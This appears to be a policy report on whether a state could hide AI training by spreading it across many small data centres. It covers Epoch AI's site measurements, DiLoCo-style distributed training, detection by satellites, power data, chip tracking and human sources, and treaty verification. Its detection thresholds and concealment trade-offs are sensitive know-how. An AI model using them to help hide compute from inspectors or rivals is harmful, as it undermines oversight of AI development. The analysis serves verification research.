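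The Pentagon's plans show that building data centres at many sites can quickly draw local coverage in many places. It wants to build up to a dozen military data centres near Anchorage, Healy and Fairbanks in Alaska, and by September 2026 local radio was already covering the likely noise (Herbert, 2026, *Forget jets and helicopters*). The Army has named nine bases in nine states where companies can lease land for power plants and data centres (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Cook also cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. People near these bases can find out that a data centre is coming, and fight it, without learning what it will compute.

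### Measuring a site from public evidence

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project has no legal power to demand information, yet it has located a large share of the world's AI chips. Its researchers start from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and they often find one site while looking for another. When they know only the county, they search satellite images for newly cleared land, then for the outdoor cooling and power equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised Amazon's buildings because they had seen the same design in Indiana. They also use permits for details missing from the images. An air permit usually lists the number and power of the backup generators, and an application may include blueprints.

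To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and uses a simple formula:

power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates each unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 megawatts.

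Few checks are that clean. Where Epoch AI has another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers used those same values to adjust the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They estimate that their figures for the electrical power of a site's computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. They have also made larger mistakes, and once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

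The project began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and its estimated share had reached 46% by 3 December 2026, the latest estimate. The other 54% is a poor measure of how much a state could hide, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Most of the missing chips are probably in buildings that nobody has tried to hide.

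The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks more closely at what images can establish. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so it is not an independent check on that work. The first of the study's two sites is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The author compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with press releases from the builder, Khazna. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

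The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The author identified a third substation there and inferred from its size that it could supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's announcement. xAI was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

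The author concludes that satellite images are good for following a data centre's construction but poor for finding one that nobody has mentioned, because the buildings can look too generic. The images cannot show the chips, although one taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. They therefore work best once a press release, a permit or a neighbour's complaint has revealed the location.

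### What extra sites would add

Dispersal could mainly hide a data centre's location and total size from the public. If a ministry replaced one 100-megawatt site with ten 10-megawatt sites, each would look much like one of the several thousand ordinary data centres in the United States, and a passer-by would have little reason to ask what it was for. Anyone who did ask would get no answer in either case, because the exemption covers the purpose.

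But each of the ten would need land, a power connection, backup generators and contractors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one town has a 30% chance of mounting serious opposition. A single site would then have a 70% chance of a quiet life. With ten sites in ten towns, the chance that at least one town objects is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Dispersal would make the ministry far less likely to lose the whole programme to a local campaign, but far more likely to face a campaign somewhere. If small sites attract less anger, the chance of a campaign somewhere falls, but even at 5% per town it would still be higher than the single site's 30%. Dispersal here does more to protect the programme from refusal than to keep it secret.

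A ministry may not mind much if the public finds the data centre. The NSA kept its work secret at a well-known address, and France's defence ministry itself announced ASGARD's location. Distributed training would therefore give a lawful programme little extra protection from public discovery, and could leave it worse off. The gain would be larger for a programme whose existence would cause a scandal, but each extra landlord and contractor would also be a greater risk of exposure.

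Foreign intelligence services can read all of this too. After the Tribune published Bluffdale's water use, analysts in Moscow and Beijing could try the calculation Sherman had warned about, using satellite images and intercepts as well. A permit may therefore help a rival locate a site even if it causes the ministry no trouble at home.

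## How far can training be spread out, and at what cost?

A foreign intelligence service might struggle to find a programme split among many sites, but that matters only if a state can train a large model that way. Splitting up training also costs money, which the formula for added gain left out. Companies already train across several big data centres joined by fast private links, at little extra cost. Training over ordinary internet connections works too, but the best-documented large run used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest known model.

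### Why chips need fast links

At each step of training, chips merge their adjustments to the model, which are called gradients. Merging at every step keeps each group of chips on an identical copy of the model. But a gradient contains one number per parameter, so each group has to send out data about as large as the model itself at every step.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each. Its gradient comes to

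70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 1,120 gigabits

If a step takes 10 seconds, a site has to send 112 gigabits a second for months on end. If it sent the same amount only once every 500 steps, the average would be

1,120 ÷ (500 × 10) ≈ 0.22 gigabits a second

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if every gradient were sent over a typical home connection.

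### How DiLoCo works

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a loop:

1. Every site loads a full copy of the model and takes its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with, and sends the difference.
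4. The system averages the differences from all the sites.
5. An "outer" update shifts the shared starting copy by that average, plus some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every site loads the result and begins again.

With k sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ_start − θ_i)

where θ_start is the shared copy and θ_i is what site i ended up with. Sites only need to communicate once every H steps.

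The copies drift apart between exchanges, so it wasn't obvious that averaging them would give a good model. The DiLoCo paper tested the method on a model of 150 million parameters, using eight sites and 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500). DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation; lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. Going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

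Those models were tiny. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how the method behaves as models grow. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on up to eight sites, with an exchange every 30 steps, and fitted curves to predict the loss (the model's prediction error) at larger sizes. With eight sites, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. They then checked the curves on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. At 10 billion, training on two sites did slightly better than ordinary training, and training on four did 0.29% worse.

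A 1% difference in loss matters more than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is like cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

### What the later versions changed

The 0.22 gigabits a second in the example is an average, and the original DiLoCo needs a faster link because its sites stop work during the exchange. On a 0.22-gigabit link, the exchange would take as long as the 500 steps before it, leaving the chips idle half the time. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, a model of 405 billion parameters that synchronises every 100 steps needs about 34 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 324 for ordinary training.

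Douillard, Donchev and colleagues made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Sites send the model in fragments, one after another, instead of all at once, and keep training while a fragment is in transit. They also round each number they send to 4 bits, which in the 70-billion example would cut 1,120 gigabits to 280. In a test with two sites and a one-billion-parameter model, the sites exchanged 400 times fewer bits than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model. The team estimates that the longest of these runs would take 8.75 hours over a 1-gigabit link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training and 6.75 hours with an unlimited connection.

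The sites still had to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. A Google team removed that constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back updated fragments. A broken site misses some rounds and rejoins later. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for a single system that reorganises itself around failures. (The groups could all be in one building, so this isn't an argument for distance, although tolerance of lost sites would also help if a rival attacked some of them.)

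The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, even though the slowest group trailed the fastest by 18%. That would suit a state that had to use a mixture of chips because of export controls.

The paper's quality tests stop at 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The run used a real long-distance network, but the model is small by current standards.

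### The largest runs so far

The best-documented large run over the internet is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that makes

6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

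Up to 20 participants contributed in each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They used a variant of DiLoCo that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to 2 bits, which cut traffic 146-fold. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

According to the paper, no participant downloaded at more than 500 megabits a second, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its compression settings imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes, and every participant had to download about 20 updates per round, which would take over ten minutes at that speed. The real links probably ran at several gigabits a second, which is easy for a commercial data centre but not for an ordinary office.

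Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

| Run | Where the chips were | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
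| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | Up to 14 machines on the internet | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Up to 20 participants on the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Marin 535B, late 2026 | One cluster of 11 racks | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Probably a few neighbouring buildings | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 (estimate) |
| Grok 4, 2025 | One site | about 5 × 10^26 |

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is the least favourable comparison for distributed training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for the main phase. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reported a plan to use 11 Nvidia racks for about three months. Those racks hold 792 chips and, at about 200 kilowatts each including cooling, draw a little over 2 megawatts. One large room can therefore deliver more than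 five times the computation of Covenant-72B, so a ministry that wanted a model of Covenant's size would have no reason to spread out the training.

Covenant-72B may no longer be the largest internet run. In *Orion-100B*, a developer writing as macrocosmosai has since announced training at the scale of a hundred billion parameters. 0G, which sells decentralised computing, points to its own 107-billion-parameter run from 2025, although that was a software test, not a finished model. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a trillion-parameter run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. However, parameter counts are a poor guide to computation, because a developer can train a huge model on very little data.

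Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B came about fifteen months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation, which is growth of about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gap with leading models would not close.

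### A few large sites on private fibre

A state could train a model across several data centres, as the largest companies do. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model this way, and quotes an analyst's figure of more than $10 billion for Microsoft's deals with fibre companies. In 2025 Nvidia tested the approach by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

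Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt run at 23 American power plants works through what such a network would need. It doesn't use DiLoCo at all. The sites form a ring and synchronise after every step, as they would in one building:

- Each step takes about 5 seconds. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites must finish synchronising in a quarter of a second.
- Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 km of fibre, which is well within that limit.
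- The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, so each pair of neighbouring sites needs a link of 6 petabits a second. This is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.
- The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the chips at least $150 billion.

Because the copies of the model stay identical, spreading out the training doesn't lower the model's quality or require extra chips. The state would pay for the network, wait up to five more days on a 100-day run, and need permits and skilled labour in many places instead of one. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power, and its *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that they are still planning several multi-gigawatt sites.

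The smallest of the 23 sites would draw about 300 megawatts, three times as much as the 100-megawatt site in the earlier examples, so this design spreads out the demand for electricity but leaves every site conspicuous. A ministry could build a smaller version by splitting a $3.8 billion, 100-megawatt programme among ten sites on a 1,000-km ring. The fibre would cost $53 million, or 1.4% of the total, at Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometre. But the ministry would have to dig up a lot of road to lay it, and each site would still draw 10 megawatts. Epoch AI also considers using more than a thousand sites, and sees little benefit in making them so small "except perhaps for concealing them".

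### Hundreds of small sites on ordinary connections

People who worry about hidden training have in mind hundreds of sites, each no bigger than an office server room, connected by commercial internet links. A treaty that required states to report only large sites would push a cheating state toward this design.

Epoch AI concluded in a review of internet training that existing techniques could probably be combined to reach the scale of today's largest models, but it doubted that volunteers and start-ups would gather enough chips this decade. The network behind Covenant-72B was about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. A state would have less trouble getting enough chips because it can buy them. It also owns every site, so it could do without the elaborate scoring system that Covenant used to catch participants who cheated. The thousandfold gap in the table is therefore probably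 due more to small budgets than to a limit of the method.

Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times the computation, and extrapolates to six times for 10,000 sites. The same curve gives about three times for 300 sites. At that rate, the earlier example of 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days would need about 300,000 of them, or 270 days with the original 100,000, to produce an equally good model. At $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts, tripling the chips would raise the equipment cost from $3.8 billion to $11.4 billion.

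The threefold figure is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating experiments with at most eight sites. The penalty shrank as models grew, so the figure may be too high for a very large model, though heavy compression could raise the penalty. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 with about half as much training text, but its text was also better, so the comparison doesn't show whether the figure is right.

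**Memory.** In DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model. Ordinary training also keeps two running averages for each parameter, which makes about 12 bytes per parameter in all:

671 × 10^9 × 12 bytes ≈ 8 terabytes

for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. DiLoCo stores two further copies, or two-thirds more, though most of that can sit in cheaper memory off the chips. A site with 333 H100s has about 27 terabytes of chip memory, which would hold at most about 2 trillion parameters, with no room left for the calculations themselves. If the ministry used 3,000 sites of 33 chips, the ceiling would be about 200 billion. This is why macrocosmosai calls the smallest participant's memory a structural limit, and puts the cost of the eight-chip machine that Covenant required at about $50 an hour. A company called Pluralis gets around the limit by splitting a model between sites, but it had shown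 this only for models of about 8 billion parameters when Epoch AI wrote its review.

Chips, cables and power supplies break regularly. The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations use a deliberately harsh assumption of one interruption per chip per year. At that rate, 300,000 chips would have about 820 interruptions a day, or nearly three at each of 300 sites. Software can deal with many of these, but the rest need a repair crew. A single campus needs one crew, while 300 sites need either 300 small crews or a travelling one with access to every site. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the original method's synchronisation "brittle" when sites lag or fail, and Decoupled DiLoCo's remedy has been shown with only a handful of sites. Covenant's engineers had to extend their training schedule when too few participants turned up, and adjust the outer update when progress stalled near the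 end.

With these figures, 300 small sites would cost the ministry about $7.6 billion more than one large site, not counting repair crews. No ministry would pay that to hide the training from a parliamentary committee, because an exemption already does so for free. It might pay that to escape a rival's sanctions or sabotage, if the sites were much harder to find. But spreading training out this way could triple the number of chips the state has to buy, and a rival can monitor chip purchases.

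### Work that tolerates slow links

Everything above concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later phases are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Most of the chip time goes into generating answers. The machines that do this need only a fresh copy of the model now and then, and don't have to exchange gradients with each other. Developers often let them work with a version two to five updates old, which avoids most of the waiting. The machines send back text, and a 10,000-token answer takes up only about 40 kilobytes.

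INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of this kind, used more than 800 machines to generate answers for a 32-billion-parameter model. It spent four times as much computation on generating answers as on training from them. Prime Intellect, which developed it, skipped pretraining by starting from an existing model, QwQ-32B. A ministry could do the same with any capable model whose parameters are public. Generating artificial training text is even easier to spread out, because each site can work alone for days. Epoch AI thinks much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt run would in practice go to these two kinds of work.

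A state could therefore keep pretraining at one site, spread out only the generation of answers, and avoid most of the extra chips that distributed training requires. The central site would still hold the model and much of the staff who know its purpose. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

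## Can foreign intelligence services find a dispersed programme?

An exemption lets a ministry refuse requests for documents, but it offers no protection from a foreign intelligence service, which makes no such requests and does not obey the other state's laws. Secrecy law helps slightly more, because the threat of prison must deter some technicians from selling information to a rival. That threat is the same whether the ministry has one site or thirty.

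The chance of discovery with a single site (p₀) and the cost of discovery (C) can therefore both be high in the formula for added gain, so dispersal could help more against a foreign intelligence service than against a parliament. But dispersal makes some kinds of evidence fainter and produces more of others, so its effect depends on how the service searches.

### Satellite and thermal images

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They concluded that finding undeclared chips would fail first as sites got smaller. In their analysis, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the chance of finding one drops sharply below that.

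The argument that smaller sites are harder to find is mostly about cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. However, the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3% is still well over 150,000, and an analyst would also have to look at the type of tower. At 1 megawatt, a data centre uses the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and at 100 kilowatts nothing on the outside is distinctive.

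The only direct test they cite is of Joshua Clymer's software for telling data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster. But even software that caught half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

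That gap matters because a programme split into a few dozen pieces could easily fall into it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each data centre. Clymer's results neither support nor contradict this.

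Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study. The study shows that analysts can find sites of that size, but more effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. Government spy satellites generally take sharper pictures than commercial ones, so a well-equipped service can probably find sites smaller than 10 megawatts, though outsiders can't say how much smaller. The figure could also overstate what analysts can find, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They describe the question of deliberate concealment as under-investigated.

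Thermal images add a little. Data centres tend to stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because their chips run constantly, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Office blocks cool down when people go home, but hospitals don't, so constant warmth justifies a closer look at a building more than an accusation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites, and says both would probably struggle to detect a hidden site that is well guarded. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could train a large model on the seabed, but that this would be a much harder way to evade a treaty than the alternatives, and that other countries would be most likely to notice it during construction or maintenance.

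Dispersal makes a programme harder to detect from open sources. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the open-source detection limit, while 20 sites of 5 or 6 megawatts would each fall below it.

### Power use

A steady load of 100 megawatts is hard to miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares large AI sites to aluminium smelters, whose transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. It adds that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more readily. An intelligence service could use the data to convince its allies without exposing a spy.

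Smaller loads blend in with many others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has counted, which together could draw more than 10,000 megawatts. To see any customer's consumption, a foreign service would need either help from the electricity company, which it is unlikely to get, or a way to break into the company's systems.

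If a foreign intelligence service did obtain detailed power readings from several sites, dispersal might give it a new clue. If the sites all stop computing to exchange updates, as the participants in Covenant-72B did in every round, their power use should in principle dip at the same time, which would not be expected of unrelated data centres.

Time also changes what there is to find. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about

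100 ÷ 1.6^5 ≈ 10 megawatts

in five years, and a state could bring it close to the detection limit without splitting it at all. A state that wants to keep up with the leading companies gets no such relief. The computation in their runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the power for a run of the same length would roughly triple every year (5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 3.1). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The arithmetic makes that easier to believe of a programme that aims at a fixed level than of one that is chasing the frontier.

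### Intercepted communications and hacking

Interception reveals little about training at a single site, because the heavy traffic between chips never leaves the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the remaining traffic, such as downloads of data and software, as modest and intermittent, and they don't estimate a size below which interception would fail.

Dispersal moves some of the heavy data traffic onto cables outside the buildings. A service that tapped one would presumably find encrypted data, but it might still see which buildings regularly exchange data, and that could lead it from a known site to an unknown one. How often this would work is hard to judge from open research. The engineers at 20 sites also have to talk to each other about faults, deliveries and schedules, and a service can intercept those conversations.

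A dispersed programme is also easier to hack. France's ASGARD has no internet connection, so a foreign hacker would need to get something or someone into the building. The sites of a dispersed programme have to exchange data throughout training, so the ministry cannot cut them off in the same way. A private fibre network would be safer than the internet, but it would still pass through much more equipment in many more places.

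A hacker who got into one site might learn about the others. Any participant in Covenant-72B could have counted the other participants from the updates it downloaded. In designs where a central machine merges the updates, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, that machine would be the obvious target.

### A full copy of the model at every site

Every site in a DiLoCo run holds the complete model, as does every site in Epoch AI's ring of power plants. A spy who gets into any one site can steal the whole model, so the ministry has to guard them all equally well.

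As well as learning about the programme, a rival that steals a copy of the model gets the finished product without buying the $3.8 billion of equipment for a 100-megawatt site. The rival can also test it, find its weaknesses, and see exactly how far the other side has got.

A model is hard to protect even at one site. Scher and Thiergart, using a definition from earlier research, describe the most capable attackers as operations comparable to about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect such operations to become far more common once AI systems can do the work of human experts. They think preventing chip theft is probably much easier, and that existing data centre security may already be good enough for it. A 2025 report, quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, judged security at leading AI companies "completely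 inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A defence ministry with security-cleared staff ought to do better than those companies, but if it dispersed its programme it would have to do so at 20 sites.

The risk depends on the training method. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each participant only ever holds part of a model. The system periodically applies random mathematical changes where the parts join. These changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but parts that a thief copies at different times no longer fit together. This adds 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

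A ministry that wanted no site to hold the full model would have to split it across several sites connected by slow links, which is much less proven at large scale than DiLoCo. If it then wanted to use the model on its own classified machines, it would probably put the parts together somewhere, and a spy could target that place instead. For now, the methods with the best record keep a full copy at every site. Distributed training therefore probably makes theft more likely (p₁ > p₀), which would make its added gain against theft negative.

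### Human sources

Koopmanschap and Barten say that smaller facilities leave fewer traces because they have fewer employees and a lower public profile. Rahman says that a dispersed programme needs a much larger team than a single data centre to buy, install and maintain its hardware, and that any member of that team could report it. They can both be right, because a dispersed programme can have fewer people at each site but more in total.

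People in a dispersed programme differ in how much they could tell a spy. A technician who replaces chips in one small hall knows an address and a type of hardware, and might believe that the hall belongs to a bank. Unlike a single-site programme, however, a dispersed one has a list of addresses that a spy could steal, held by whoever in the ministry has to send repair crews, pay rent and order spare parts for every site.

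Intelligence services can also look for a programme by watching scientists. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to leading AI models or advanced chips, and they suggest tracking where these people work. If a well-known specialist in training large models stops publishing and takes a job that nobody will discuss, a rival can suspect a secret programme without knowing where its chips are. A dispersed programme needs as many such people as a centralised one, and may need a few more who understand distributed training.

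Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as weak against states, because one country's scheme cannot easily reach insiders in another. Spy agencies have more practice at reaching foreign insiders. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because technical collection will become cheap, disinformation and noise will flood whatever it picks up, and electronic communications may become less secure. If that is right, dispersal, which protects a programme best against satellites, will help least against the human sources that are becoming more important.

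### Chips and money

A dispersed programme needs at least as many chips as a single site, and chips are easier to track than buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of data centres, partly for this reason and partly because distributed training makes small sites a concern.

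Outsiders can trace most leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had done so for all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million. Of the rest, about 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unidentified ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

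This limit is loose. A million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, and 100,000 could match the largest known training run in 90 days. The accounts therefore rule out a secret programme much bigger than any publicly known one, but not one of the same size.

The underlying data have gaps of their own:

- The unit is probably not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google the equivalent of about 5 million H100s and calls this roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the 20.2 million must be H100-equivalents.
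- The figures leave out chips that smugglers took into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, though with a lot of uncertainty.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, and does not record who uses them or where they are. If a cloud company rents its chips to somebody else, they still count as the cloud company's.

An intelligence service could fill some of these gaps, since it can see customs records, bank transfers and private sales figures that Epoch AI cannot. Its task would also differ by country. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If China's government wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents for a secret programme, it would need about 9% of the 1.12 million in the accounts. If it spread the programme over 300 small sites and the threefold penalty for slow links held, it would need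 300,000, or about 27%. It would be difficult to quietly take more than a quarter of the country's supply from companies that are short of chips. The five largest American owners have more than 70% of the world total, so 300,000 would be about 2% of their stock.

However, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. American officials can ask Nvidia about its customers, but they need spies to learn about Huawei's.

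Other purchases leave traces too. Rahman says that spending on this scale is easy to detect when a private company in a market economy does it. Banks already look for customers who split up payments to stay below a reporting limit, and Rahman suggests that regulators could check suspicious organisations' purchases of computing equipment in a similar way. This would be much harder where the state owns the banks. But every data centre needs specialised equipment from suppliers who advertise their work. Strider's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* names 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, 88 of them with documented ties to the country's armed forces or defence industry. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has a reason to make the list sound alarming. Even so, the list shows that outsiders can see the supply chain of a fairly closed country. Each extra site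 needs generators, cooling units, network equipment and a builder, which adds suppliers who might mention the job.

### What a rival would still find out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 90% chance of identifying one 100-megawatt site, but only a 10% chance of identifying any particular one of 20 small sites. The chance that it identifies at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

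Splitting a programme across 20 sites could leave its existence almost as exposed as before. On average, though, a rival would find only two of the sites, and with them a tenth of the hardware. If it counted only the chips it had found, it would estimate 10,000 instead of 100,000.

The calculation assumes that finding one site doesn't help the rival find the next, but a shared supplier, a data link or the repair crew's travel could lead from one to another. The rival might therefore find nothing for years and then find most of the programme in a month. That would make the programme's existence somewhat easier to keep secret than the 88% figure implies, but its locations much harder to hide once the first site was known.

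Dispersal still hides a programme's location best, followed by its size. But a rival can also estimate size from chip purchases, and dispersal doesn't interfere with that much. If anything, the extra chips needed for dispersed training would make the programme look bigger than it was.

Dispersal does little to hide a programme's purpose, which satellite images don't reveal even at a single large site. A rival learns the purpose from people, hacked files, and suppliers with military customers, and a dispersed programme gives it more of these sources. Dispersal may be worst at hiding progress, because anyone who steals the model from the least secure site can run it to see how capable it is.

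The harm from discovery depends on what the rival learns. A rival can impose sanctions or speed up its own programme once it knows that the dispersed programme exists and roughly what it is for. It needs the addresses of most sites to stop the training by sabotaging the hardware, since training can continue after a few sites are lost. Dispersal therefore protects a state more against sabotage than against sanctions or a race.

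## What could treaty inspectors find, and would an exemption bind them?

No treaty that limits AI training is in force, so nobody has yet inspected a data centre to look for a forbidden training run. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits and comes with a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, and China's official account had one line on the subject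 (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

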